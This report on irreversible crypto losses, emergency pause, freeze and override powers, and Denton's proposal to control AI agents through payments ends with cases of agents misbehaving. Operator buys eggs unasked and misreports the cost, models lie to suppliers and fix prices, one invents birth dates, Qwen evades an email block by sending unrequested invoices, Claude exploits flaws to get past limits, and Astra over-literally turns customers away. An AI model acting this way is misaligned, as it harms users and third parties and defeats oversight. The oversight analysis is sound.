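In 2017, many companies kept ether in multi-signature wallets made by the software company Parity Technologies. These wallets require several people to approve a payment, so a single dishonest or careless employee can't empty them. To avoid repeating the same code, hundreds of the wallets relied on one component. It was poorly protected, and in November an anonymous user gained control of it and destroyed it.

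Parity counted 587 blocked wallets containing 513,774 ether, according to its account quoted by Sophos. Early estimates valued the ether at nearly $300 million, but Vice reported that Parity's figure was closer to $150 million. At the price Sophos gives for that week, the 513,774 ether was worth about $170 million.

None of the four meanings of irreversibility starts from quite this situation, because there was no payment to reverse. The ether is still at the same addresses and the owners still have their keys. They can all sign the same instruction, but the code that would carry it out no longer exists. The ether therefore cannot be spent, although nobody wrote that restriction, and nobody has the authority to lift it.

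Several attempts to fix this have failed or stalled. In 2018 the Ethereum community rejected a proposal to restore the component. A scheme from November 2025 offers owners substitute tokens that donors would fund. A newer draft, *EIP-XXXX*, written on behalf of affected owners, would define a general class of destroyed components and restore the code of any that qualified. In its main version, restoration would go ahead only if owners of at least half the affected ether consented and owners of less than 10 percent objected.

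The draft argues that this would not be a bailout, because it would take no ether from anyone and the owners did nothing wrong. It also warns that a future upgrade might remove dormant data from the live ledger, which would settle the matter without anyone having decided it. One critic in the discussion predicted that developers would give the proposal little attention because restoring the code would set a precedent. The owners' case seems strong on fairness, but the worry about precedent is also reasonable, because each exception makes it harder to refuse the next group with a sympathetic story.

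The DAO's members had a stronger case for intervention than the owners of the locked Parity wallets, because doing nothing would have left a thief with a large share of all ether. The Parity wallets held only about half a percent of the ether in existence in 2017, and leaving them locked does not enrich a thief.

A similar failure could affect restricted money. If every food allowance depended on one program and it stopped working, no holder could pay, even though nobody had stolen anything. A ministry could include a fallback that let holders spend, say, 20 euros a day without restriction once the rule had been unavailable for several hours. The fallback would need a low cap because it would give dishonest people a reason to disable the program, but a few improper purchases would do less harm than leaving all the holders unable to buy food.

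### Compound: rewards that users were not owed

Compound, a DeFi lending service, rewarded lenders and borrowers with its own token, COMP. COMP holders voted on changes to the code, and in September 2021 they voted 729,781 to none for an update meant to make the rewards more flexible. According to Compound (2021), the update took effect on 29 September and contained an error that let some users claim far more COMP than they were owed.

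The software couldn't distinguish undeserved rewards from deserved ones, because its own code had calculated both. According to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*, Compound Labs founder Robert Leshner said that nobody had controls to stop the payouts and that any change required a seven-day process. This process included a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving a change and carrying it out. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that Compound had adopted it partly to stop anyone rushing malicious code through.

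The delay now kept a bad change in place. It had also failed to prevent the mistake. A timelock gives people time to examine a change, but they can still miss an error, as happened when the faulty update went through the same process.

Within hours, a user proposed suspending all rewards. Voters supported the proposal, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software that claimed COMP for their customers. It would also have withheld rewards from people whose claims were correct. A narrower fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the error.

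Leshner had first estimated the worst case at 280,000 COMP, but by then more tokens had flowed from a reserve into the faulty contract, bringing the final total to about 493,000. Users returned 163,000, left 130,000 unclaimed, and kept about 200,000, worth about $60 million at the time, when COMP traded at roughly $300.

Since the ledger had no refund procedure, Leshner appealed directly to the recipients. *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) describes him pleading with people to return the tokens and threatening to report the money to the US tax authority as income if they didn't. About 45 percent of the wrongly claimed tokens came back, which is surprisingly high for a system that couldn't compel anybody to return them. It is hard to say how much of this was due to honesty and how much to fear of being reported.

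A follow-up proposal shows that a reward is much easier to correct before someone claims it. The software could subtract the excess from credits that users hadn't yet claimed. For tokens that users had already claimed, it could only record what each user owed, with no way to recover it.

The same mistake could happen with the food allowance's 10-euro rebate for buying fruit and vegetables. If the software pays 100 euros instead of 10 to 50,000 holders, the ministry has overpaid by 4.5 million euros. Most holders will probably assume the payment is correct and spend it. If the ministry then deducts 90 euros from the next month's allowance, people who did nothing wrong will be short of food because of the ministry's error. A cap on the total rebate the software can pay in one day would stop such an error earlier, even if nobody had noticed it.

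### Drift: twelve minutes or two and a half hours?

On 1 April 2026, attackers stole about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people trade through smart contracts. The code worked as designed. According to DL News' *Drift to issue 'recovery tokens' in wake of $295m hack*, the attackers gained control of the exchange's administrative powers by tricking its administrators into approving bogus transactions.

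TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) and the Travers Smith briefing give the most widely repeated account, that the money was gone in 12 minutes. But Hypernative's *The Drift Exploit* (2026) reports losses of about $17.5 million in the first 12 minutes, with the rest going out over about two and a half hours.

Hypernative sells monitoring software, which looks more useful if the theft was slow, but its timeline fits the times in Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) fairly well. Drift valued users' holdings at 16:06 UTC, just before the attack, and recorded their balances at 18:31:47, when it paused the exchange. Drift therefore took nearly two and a half hours to stop trading, though the thieves may have stopped withdrawing money before then.

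The discrepancy matters for oversight. If everything left within 12 minutes, even an alert person who paused the exchange after half an hour would have saved nothing. If Hypernative is right and the later withdrawals were fairly steady, about $2 million was leaving each minute, and the same person would have saved roughly $230 million. Designers shouldn't count on withdrawals being that slow. Only automatic limits or delays would have helped in both cases.

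Drift had automatic limits on withdrawals, but the attackers had captured administrative powers that let them raise those limits. No timelock delayed such changes, so there was no time to catch the deception. This was the opposite of the problem at Compound, where a delay had prolonged an error. Drift has since made timelocks on sensitive operations a requirement for reopening.

The same weakness could undermine a spending restriction. Even if a ministry's software checks every basket correctly, someone who deceives two officials into adding a fake grocer to the approved list can collect food money through payments that satisfy every rule. An attacker could also deceive officials into removing legitimate shops from the list, which would leave shoppers unable to spend their food money there.

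Very little of the stolen money has come back. In Drift's account from May 2026, about $293 million in ether was sitting in four publicly visible wallets that only the thieves could move it from. Drift and its partners had frozen about $3.4 million in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and hoped to obtain a warrant allowing the issuer to destroy those tokens and reissue them to Drift. That sum was equivalent to only about 5 percent of the roughly $71 million in USDC that the thieves had taken, according to an earlier update from Drift. The issuer's power to freeze stablecoins is of little use once a thief has exchanged them for ether.

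A court can sometimes help by freezing stolen money. After a theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, Abu Dhabi courts granted a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Such an order can stop companies from handling the money, but it doesn't give anyone the thief's private key. Occasionally someone can move funds without the key, as happened with part of the money stolen from KelpDAO.

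Drift therefore plans to compensate its users mostly from new money. Users receive one recovery token for each dollar of verified loss, and each token is a claim on a pool that will grow with Drift's revenue. Tether, another stablecoin issuer, has committed up to $127.5 million to the relaunch and recovery, and other partners have committed up to $20 million. Tether's contribution depends on Drift's revenue, and part of the package is loans.

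Users can redeem their tokens once the pool exceeds $5 million. If every token were still outstanding at that point, each would be worth about 1.7 cents. Someone who had lost $200 could take about $3.40 and give up the rest of the claim, or wait for the pool to reach the full $295 million that Drift counts as losses. Drift presents the plan as a way to make users whole, but DL News says filling the pool could take years.

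### Why a quick response is not enough

| | What went wrong | How long the loss took | How long the response took | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | A flaw in the code let an attacker take ether | Less than a day | 33 days to change the ledger | The stolen ether, on the main Ethereum ledger |
| Parity, 2017 | An outsider destroyed code that 587 wallets needed | Moments | No repair in nine years | Nothing from the locked wallets |
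| Compound, 2021 | A faulty update let users claim too much | Up to nine days | Nine days to fix the code | About 45 percent of the wrongly claimed tokens |
| Drift, 2026 | Attackers deceived the administrators | 12 minutes or about two and a half hours | Nearly two and a half hours to pause | By May, about $3.4 million frozen and a plan to pay users from future income |

Drift reacted much faster than The DAO's rescuers, yet it recovered far less. The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether in place for weeks, while Drift's attackers could move the money immediately and sent most of it to another blockchain within hours. A slow response can succeed if the money can't leave in the meantime. Designers of agent payment systems might therefore achieve more by delaying large or unusual payments than by trying to get human supervisors to react in seconds.

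Whether to impose such a delay should depend on who would suffer from it. Holding a company's unusual transfer of 50,000 euros until the next morning is usually a nuisance, but a person whose food payment is held overnight is harmed that evening as much as if it had been refused.

Four famous failures can't show how often delays work. Journalists and security companies write about large losses, whereas a timelock that lets someone spot a bad update in time may leave no trace beyond a cancelled vote. The firms that publish the most detailed accounts also often sell protection against theft. None of the accounts attributes the harmful decision to an AI agent, so although they show what happens to money after a mistake or a theft, they are not evidence of how often agents will cause one.

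There is even less evidence about restrictions, because a refused payment usually leaves no entry on a public ledger. Parity is the closest equivalent among the four cases, but its wallets were unusually visible because they held so much ether.

The scale of these cases may also make recovery look easier than it would be for an agent's mistakes. Ethereum's users changed the ledger for a theft worth 4 percent of the network, and Drift's losses were large enough to attract a nine-figure support package. An agent could instead make 10,000 wrong decisions worth 20 euros each, spread across thousands of people. The total would be 200,000 euros, but few victims would find it worth hiring a lawyer, and no one would organise a change to the ledger for them. They would get their money back only if the designer had arranged for refunds before the agent made its first payment.

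## Powers to pause, freeze or reverse payments

In some payment systems, named people have emergency powers to pause a contract, freeze assets or override a ledger entry. These powers can save money that the normal rules would let a thief keep, but their holders can also use them to stop or take legitimate payments. Holders used them publicly in response to several large thefts in 2026, which provided some evidence of how quickly the powers work and what they miss.

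### Five powers compared

Pausing a contract switches off some or all of its functions for everyone. Freezing an address stops one holder from moving certain assets. An override moves assets without the owner's private key. A timelock delays a change or payment so that people have time to object. A payment provider can also suspend an account or refuse an agent's instructions.

| Power | Who usually holds it | How fast it works | What it cannot reach |
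|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The contract's developers or a small committee | Seconds once enough of them have signed, but someone has to notice the problem first | Money that has already left the contract |
| Freeze | A stablecoin's issuer, or the operators of a network acting together | Minutes to days | For an issuer, anything except its own coins; for a network, anything that has moved elsewhere |
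| Override | A majority of a network, or a council that can change its code | Days to weeks in the best-known cases | Assets on other networks |
| Timelock | It runs automatically, but someone needs the authority to cancel the change | A fixed period, often several days | Harm that nobody notices before the period ends |
| Cutting off access | A bank, card network or payment company | At the next attempted payment | Money already paid, and accounts with other providers |

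Suppose an AI agent releases 200 euros in stablecoins to a fraudulent seller. Pausing the escrow contract would protect only later buyers. The issuer could freeze the money if the seller hadn't yet exchanged it. An override could return the money by changing the ledger, but nobody would do that for 200 euros. Cutting off the agent would prevent further mistakes. A one-day timelock on payments to new sellers might have prevented this one, but only if somebody had checked the seller during that day.

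### KelpDAO: 46 minutes and 58 hours

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards elsewhere. Holders can move it between Ethereum and about 20 other networks through a bridge, a program that locks tokens on one network and releases them on another. On 18 April 2026, thieves deceived the single service that verified transfers for the bridge, which then released 116,500 rsETH worth about $292 million. Investigators' early findings pointed to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

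Galaxy Research (2026) and BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) together give a fairly complete timeline.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 17:35 | The bridge releases the tokens in one transaction |
| 18:21 | KelpDAO pauses its contracts |
| 18:52 | An emergency group at Aave, a DeFi lending service, freezes the markets for rsETH |
| 20 April, 02:28 | The same group freezes Aave's ether markets on several networks |
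| 21 April, 03:35 | The Arbitrum Security Council moves 30,766 ether out of the thieves' reach |

The pause blocked further attempts to steal from the bridge, including one for another 40,000 rsETH (about $95 million). It could not undo the original theft, and even a pause one minute after the first transaction would have been too late to prevent it.

The thieves mostly used the stolen tokens as collateral to borrow an estimated $236 million in ether from Aave and other lenders, with no intention of repaying it. Aave's emergency group, which needed signatures from five of its nine members to act, stopped new loans against rsETH 77 minutes after the theft.

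The later freeze of Aave's ether markets affected many people who had never used rsETH. BlockSec puts the combined reserves of the affected markets at more than $6.7 billion. It argues that the freeze was necessary because a thief could otherwise have drained ether from markets on other networks in the same way. Depositors couldn't withdraw mainly because borrowers and other depositors had already emptied the pools. But the freeze also blocked new deposits, which might have let some of them withdraw, so Aave reopened its main Ethereum market to deposits on 21 April.

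Some of the borrowed ether was on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on Ethereum for security. Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 members, and any nine of them can change the network's core code without delay. The council altered the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that it would accept an instruction in the thieves' name without their key. The instruction sent the ether, worth about $71 million, to an address controlled by Arbitrum's voters. The council restored the original code in the same transaction. According to Travers Smith, one member described "countless hours of debates" beforehand, and law enforcement gave advice.

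The freeze came 58 hours after the theft and worked only because the thieves had left the ether where it was. It covered about 29 percent of the ether they had gathered by then. The other 75,700 ether was on Ethereum, where the council has no authority. A partial freeze can prompt thieves to move the remaining funds sooner. Galaxy Research reports that the thieves began moving the rest immediately after the intervention. By early on 22 April they had scattered, or were scattering, about 50,000 ether, according to BlockSec.

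### Who gets the frozen ether?

In the notice that announced the transfer, the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council left the choice of who should receive the money to Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the network.

Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other companies proposed on 25 April that the DAO release the ether to a fund for victims of the theft. Voters strongly supported this in a non-binding poll. On 1 May, however, lawyers served the DAO with a restraining notice on behalf of people to whom North Korea owed damages, including Han Kim and Yong Kim, relatives of a man whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000. A US court awarded the Kims $330 million in 2015, according to DL News. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a post on Arbitrum's forum, addressed the notice directly to the DAO.

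The creditors argued that if North Korea had carried out the theft, the ether was North Korean property that they could claim. An obvious objection is that a thief doesn't own what he steals. Aave LLC, a US company in the Aave group, asked the court to cancel the notice, or to make the creditors post a bond of at least $300 million to cover any damage from the delay.

On 8 May, Judge Margaret Garnett allowed the vote and the transfer to go ahead, on condition that the restraint follow the ether to Aave LLC. She also protected anyone who voted or helped carry out the transfer, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. She did not decide whether the creditors could take the ether.

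The companies amended their proposal on 11 May to match the order. Under Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), Aave LLC would hold the ether but could not spend, lend or distribute it without the court's permission. A vote in favour would therefore transfer the ether without releasing any of it to the victims. The binding vote and the judge's ruling on the creditors' claim were still pending at that point, and the companies expected to borrow replacement funds in the meantime.

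The code change took a single transaction, but **Aave Liquidates Kelp Hacker Positions as Arbitrum Vote Clears Path** estimates that the full binding vote takes about 49 days, and litigation could take longer. The council's success also exposed the ether to a competing claim. The creditors could hardly have served a notice on the thieves, but they could serve one on a known group with the power to release the money.

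### Freezes by issuers and networks

Stablecoin issuers faced a much larger test in October 2026, when North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance. Tether and Circle froze $2.38 billion on the day Binance disclosed the incident, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) attributes $823 million of this to Circle and more than $1.5 billion to Tether.

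By 23 November, the US government had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is a little under half of the stolen money and a far larger share than in the Drift theft.

Money that has been frozen still has to be recovered. On 1 December, an Abu Dhabi judge approved a six-week deadline for holders of assets from the theft to hand them over, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). The recovered assets will stay separate while the courts settle who owns them.

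Freezes can also affect innocent people. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) points out that not all the wallets the issuers froze belonged to the hackers. Someone who sold a car for stablecoins could have their wallet frozen because the buyer paid with stolen money.

The operators of a network can sometimes freeze assets that have no issuer. In May 2025, thieves stole from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who run the computers that process its transactions, refused to process any from the thieves' addresses. This trapped part of the money, but not what had already moved to Ethereum. The validators later voted to move the trapped assets without the thieves' keys so that Cetus could repay its users. The freeze had become an override within weeks, much as in the KelpDAO case, but it needed validators across the network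 to cooperate, not just nine people.

Arbitrum's council used its power again on 30 October, six months after it took what had seemed an extraordinary step in April. This time it acted on assets from the Binance theft, which Brooks (2026) values at $30 million in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*. In December, a vote on giving the assets to Binance exceeded the minimum turnout of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

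### How long should a timelock be?

A timelock delays the repair of a bad change as well as the change itself, as happened at Compound. The best length for a timelock depends largely on how many more problems people would find in a longer review.

Suppose an error escapes review and costs users 10,000 euros a day once it takes effect. Everyone notices it at that point, but the repair must wait through the same timelock as the original change. The error therefore costs 10,000 euros under a one-day timelock and 70,000 euros under a seven-day one.

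If reviewers have a 50 percent chance of spotting the error each day, it escapes a one-day review half the time and a seven-day review less than 1 percent of the time. The expected cost is 5,000 euros with the one-day timelock and about 550 euros with the seven-day one. But if reviewers who miss the error on the first day never find it, it escapes half the time in both cases, and the expected cost with the seven-day timelock is 35,000 euros. The longer timelock is therefore worth having only if somebody keeps looking for errors after the first day.

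Arbitrum handles the problem with a slow route and a fast one. An ordinary transfer that voters approve takes effect after roughly eight days, according to Particle.news' *Arbitrum Backs $71 Million ETH Release as Aave Completes rsETH Liquidations*. The Security Council can skip the wait. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an urgent software repair that the council completed about two hours after the foundation raised the alarm. In May 2026 the council fixed a flaw in one of Arbitrum's timelock contracts, which took just under three days, according to a later notice from the foundation. No funds were at risk on either occasion.

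The fast route weakens the protection, because an attacker who obtained nine council members' keys could also avoid the delay. L2Beat, which rates networks like Arbitrum, gives its highest rating only to those that have removed this kind of unilateral power. No major network of this type had earned that rating by April, according to Galaxy Research.

A designer could instead let protective changes take effect at once and delay only risky ones. For example, lowering a withdrawal limit would be immediate, while raising it would take three days. Protective changes are harder to identify when money carries restrictions. Removing a grocer from the list for the 200-euro food allowance protects the ministry against fraud, but it could leave holders with nowhere to spend the allowance. The ministry might remove a suspect grocer immediately if another approved shop was nearby, and otherwise keep the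 grocer on the list with a low daily cap while it investigated.

### Denton's proposal to govern agents through payments

So far these powers have protected money from thieves. In 2025 Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations, suggested on the Bank's staff blog that similar powers could keep AI agents under control. Posts on the blog give the writers' own views.

Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* starts from the difficulty of switching off an agent whose software is spread across several cloud services and countries. Governments can try to control the development of powerful models by monitoring advanced chips, but this gives them less control over how people use existing models. Access to payments makes an agent considerably more capable, because it can then hire people, rent more computers or buy advertising.

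Payments are also easy to measure, and a small number of banks, card networks and payment companies handle most of them. These companies already watch for money laundering and block payments to people under sanctions. Denton argues that they could monitor and block agents' payments in a similar way, and that withdrawing access could work as a "de facto 'kill switch'". These controls wouldn't have to catch every payment to make undesirable behaviour much harder.

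He lists five possible measures:

- Owners would have to register wallets that agents control.
- Companies would manage more strictly how software connects to payment services.
- Agent-controlled wallets would have limits on their purpose, or caps on the number or value of payments.
- Payment systems would flag unusual activity by agents and escalate it.
- Authorities would have powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

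People would keep their existing freedom to spend, and the tighter rules would apply only to agents. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling". Unhobbling a model means making it more capable after training, for example by giving it tools. Access to payments is a tool that can later be withdrawn. If fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated, governments can relax the rules. Denton doesn't settle who should be in charge, but suggests that central banks, consumer regulators, industry bodies and a new authority might each have a role.

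### Do agents depend on a few companies?

The proposal depends above all on agents having to rely on a small number of payment providers. Denton recognises that an agent could hold a crypto wallet and make payments outside the banks. He replies that most of the important economic activity still runs through the regulated system, so an agent would eventually have to exchange crypto for ordinary money. He adds that even decentralised networks tend to become concentrated, for example around exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

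The second reply looks stronger than the first because an agent that buys data through x402 can receive stablecoins and spend them with sellers who accept them, without ever needing a bank. As more sellers accept stablecoins, it matters less who controls the exchange into ordinary money. But the agent would still depend on the issuer, and the Binance freezes show that issuers can block billions of dollars within hours.

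An agent could avoid the issuers by using ether, as the KelpDAO thieves did, but it would have fewer sellers to choose from and face a changing price. These drawbacks support Denton's view that imperfect controls can still discourage misuse. They are less likely to deter an operator who is determined to avoid the controls, and a government would probably most want to stop that operator's agent.

Separate rules for agents would also be difficult to apply, because a ledger doesn't show which payments agents made. An agent with its owner's card details may look exactly like the owner. Registration would therefore mostly cover owners who follow the rules, but it would still let regulators learn how ordinary agents use money. Denton suggests starting by gathering this kind of evidence.

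His claim that agents cannot act "at a meaningful scale" without financial access seems too strong. An agent can write software, send messages or break into computers without buying anything, and its operator may already have paid for the servers it runs on. Cutting off its money would limit its growth more reliably than it would stop its work.

Suspending an agent can also harm other people in ways that restoring its access doesn't undo. Suppose an agent pays 500 employees each month. If an authority suspends it on payday and restores its access a week later, some of the employees may have missed a rent payment. Anyone with the power to cut off agents would need another way to make the payments that people depend on.

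### Control, capture and moral hazard

Critics of Arbitrum's intervention were less troubled by its result than by the power it showed the council has. BlockSec points out that the council could in principle use the same method to take any asset on the network from anyone, and that only governance norms prevent it. Several people who replied to the Arbitrum notice supported the action but asked the council to publish rules on when it may act, who can ask it to, and what it must disclose afterwards.

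Defenders can say that the council acted openly, took money only from an identified thief, and left the final decision to a vote. One participant in the discussion thought it was right to separate the freeze from the final decision, because the people who froze the ether could not choose who received it. This separation protects against carelessness or favouritism, but only weakly against abuse, because a council that can rewrite the network's code can also remove any limit the code places on it. For stronger protection, the council would have to give up its unlimited power and keep a narrower one, such as being able to freeze an address for 30 days but not move its contents.

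An emergency power is also a target for thieves, as the Drift theft showed. Requiring nine signatures instead of two makes the power harder to steal, provided the signers check the instruction independently. If they all rely on the same summary of what they are signing, a convincing false summary could deceive all nine.

Travers Smith warns that investigators might also trace stolen assets to the wrong address by mistake. The innocent owner might then have a claim against whoever received the assets, and possibly against those who moved them. This risk is fairly low in a single large theft with a clear trail, but it will grow if councils begin to intervene in smaller and less certain cases.

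Some powers are unintended. After thieves took about $320 million from a bridge called Wormhole in 2022, some of the assets ended up in Oasis, a DeFi service. According to Travers Smith, the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to recover them by using a known weakness in the code. A list of the service's official powers would not have told users that this was possible. Requiring services to disclose every way someone could move users' money might therefore do more for ordinary users than banning emergency powers.

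Rescues also raise concerns about moral hazard, because projects that expect others to cover their losses have less reason to pay for safer arrangements. Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) describes this worry about the coordinated rescue that followed the KelpDAO theft, to which DeFi companies and their founders had promised more than $300 million by the end of April. KelpDAO had relied on one verifier when it could have used several, and Aave had allowed unusually large loans against rsETH, up to 93 percent of its value.

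Most of the people whom the rescue helped had not made these choices, and many of them probably didn't know about them. Letting them lose their savings to discourage their service providers from taking risks would have been harsh. It is also hard to rely on a freeze that depends on where a thief leaves the money. A better response to moral hazard is to make help conditional on safer behaviour afterwards. LayerZero, the company whose service verified the KelpDAO transfers, has said that it will no longer verify messages for any project that uses only one verifier. KelpDAO maintains that LayerZero's own documentation presented that arrangement as the default.

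### Should an AI agent hold an emergency power?

Speed is the best reason to let software intervene. People took 46 minutes to pause KelpDAO's contracts and nearly two and a half hours to pause Drift. A monitoring agent could react in seconds. That would have been too late for the first KelpDAO transaction, but it could matter a great deal in a theft carried out in stages.

American stock exchanges already pause trading automatically at a fixed, published threshold. They stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. In payments, the agents that the Atlanta Fed described can trigger a block on one customer's access through a risk score. BlockSec recommends monitoring that allows a response within minutes, and advertises software that detects and blocks attacks. There seems to be no well-documented case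 of an AI agent using its own judgement to pause a whole payment system.

False alarms would be a serious problem, because real emergencies are rare. An agent that checks a system once a minute and raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks would pause the system needlessly about five times a year. If a real attack happened once every two years and the agent always caught it, more than 90 percent of its pauses would still be mistakes.

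That might be acceptable for an exchange if each pause lasted ten minutes and a justified one could save $95 million. It would be harder to justify for food payments, where every false alarm would leave people unable to pay at the till. An attacker who learned what triggered the agent's alarm could also set it off deliberately, to cause disruption or to demand money for stopping.

It therefore seems reasonable to give an agent a narrow power to pause payments. For example, it could block transfers above 10,000 euros for up to 15 minutes and alert a person, while small purchases continued. The pause would end automatically unless that person extended it. The agent would also need a limit on how often it could pause transfers, because it could otherwise block them indefinitely by imposing four 15-minute pauses every hour.

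The case for giving an agent the power to override a ledger is much weaker. Once a freeze has stopped the money from moving, nobody needs to decide within seconds who should have it. A mistaken override takes someone's property, and it may be impossible to recover if the recipient spends it. The same caution applies to letting an agent raise limits, approve new recipients or shorten timelocks, because an attacker who deceived the agent could use any of these powers to move money out.

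## How AI agents have behaved with money and limits

How much power an agent should hold depends partly on what agents have done with the access people have given them. An agent can fail because it misunderstands its instructions, because it pursues a task past a limit, or because someone misleads it. These failures need different remedies. For example, clearer wording helps with a misunderstanding but does little about an agent that recognises a limit and works around it.

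### A dozen eggs for 31 dollars

Denton mentions a small purchase from early 2025 as a harmless example of an agent exceeding its authority. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, was trying out Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He also logged it in to grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there, as he recounts in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

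Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added delivery, service and priority fees, a bag charge and a tip, for a total of $31.43.

Operator misunderstood Fowler's request to find eggs and bought them. As a safeguard against such mistakes, OpenAI required Operator to ask the user to confirm any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but it didn't ask Fowler. OpenAI told him that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" didn't ask, which suggests that his case was not the only one.

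Nothing outside the model stopped the payment, because the browser was logged in and the card was saved. Under a protocol such as AP2, the purchase would have needed a mandate, which Fowler had never signed. Operator then wrongly reported the total as $19.68, so anyone relying only on its reports to supervise it would have underestimated the loss by more than a third.

According to AARP, OpenAI's later agent mode is supposed to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Requiring it to ask is sensible, but Operator was also supposed to ask before making a purchase.

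### Agents in charge of a business

Researchers have since given agents much more freedom. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which a model has $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation as a test of whether a model can manage a business coherently over a long period. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives detailed results for three models.

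Other trials used real money. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café where an agent did the ordering and hiring while people served the customers. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial in which a research group gave one agent an existing phone app to promote. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the same group had seven agents start businesses from nothing. The most recent trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes it in more detail.

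| Trial | Models and runs | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, six runs each | $500, simulated | Average final balances of $9,235, $14,428 and $10,537 |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | One agent running on Google's Gemini | $21,000 | About $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 spent in the first month |
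| Existing phone app, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, one run of 24 hours | $350 | No new revenue and $250.50 left |
| Seven new businesses, 2026 | Seven models, one run of 72 hours each | $300 each | No revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself |
| Fifteen new businesses, November–December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, five businesses each for 77 hours | $1,000 each | 12 sales, and a loss for every business |

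How the agents treated rules and other people is more informative for oversight than how much they earned. The café's agent mostly made mistakes, such as ordering 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A limit on the size of each purchase might have let all of these orders through.

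The latest models differed in how they treated rules. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to. GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. It also applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but it sold nothing. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, largely because of its advertising.

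In the vending simulation, newer models earn far more than older ones. Grok 4.3 averaged $35 after a year, while Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. The models' honesty has not improved as steadily. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up deliberately.

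GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, though Andon Labs had never seen the larger GPT-6 Astra lie. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six games it played against other models. Opus 5.5 considered such agreements about thirty times and rejected every one, so the newer model had stopped one kind of misconduct but continued another.

### Working around a limit

Bottleneck Labs told its seven agents to make as much money as they could, "starting now". One of them, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to audit code and emailed strangers to advertise the service until its email providers blocked it. It then switched to Stripe, a payment company that emails invoices for its users, and sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work nobody had ordered. An agent running on Grok 4.5 did the same for $81. People at Bottleneck Labs halted both runs when they discovered the problem,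 and voided all the invoices.

In its reasoning records, Qwen described the invoices as "a legitimate workaround for delivery". Qwen's instructions did not prohibit sending them, so the experimenters share the blame. But Qwen had recognised the email limit as a restriction and looked for a way around it.

A spending cap would not have prevented this. The agent started with $300 but invoiced other people for 41 times that amount. A designer who lets an agent request payments would therefore also need to limit the number and total value of those requests.

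Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on the tool it used to read web pages. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

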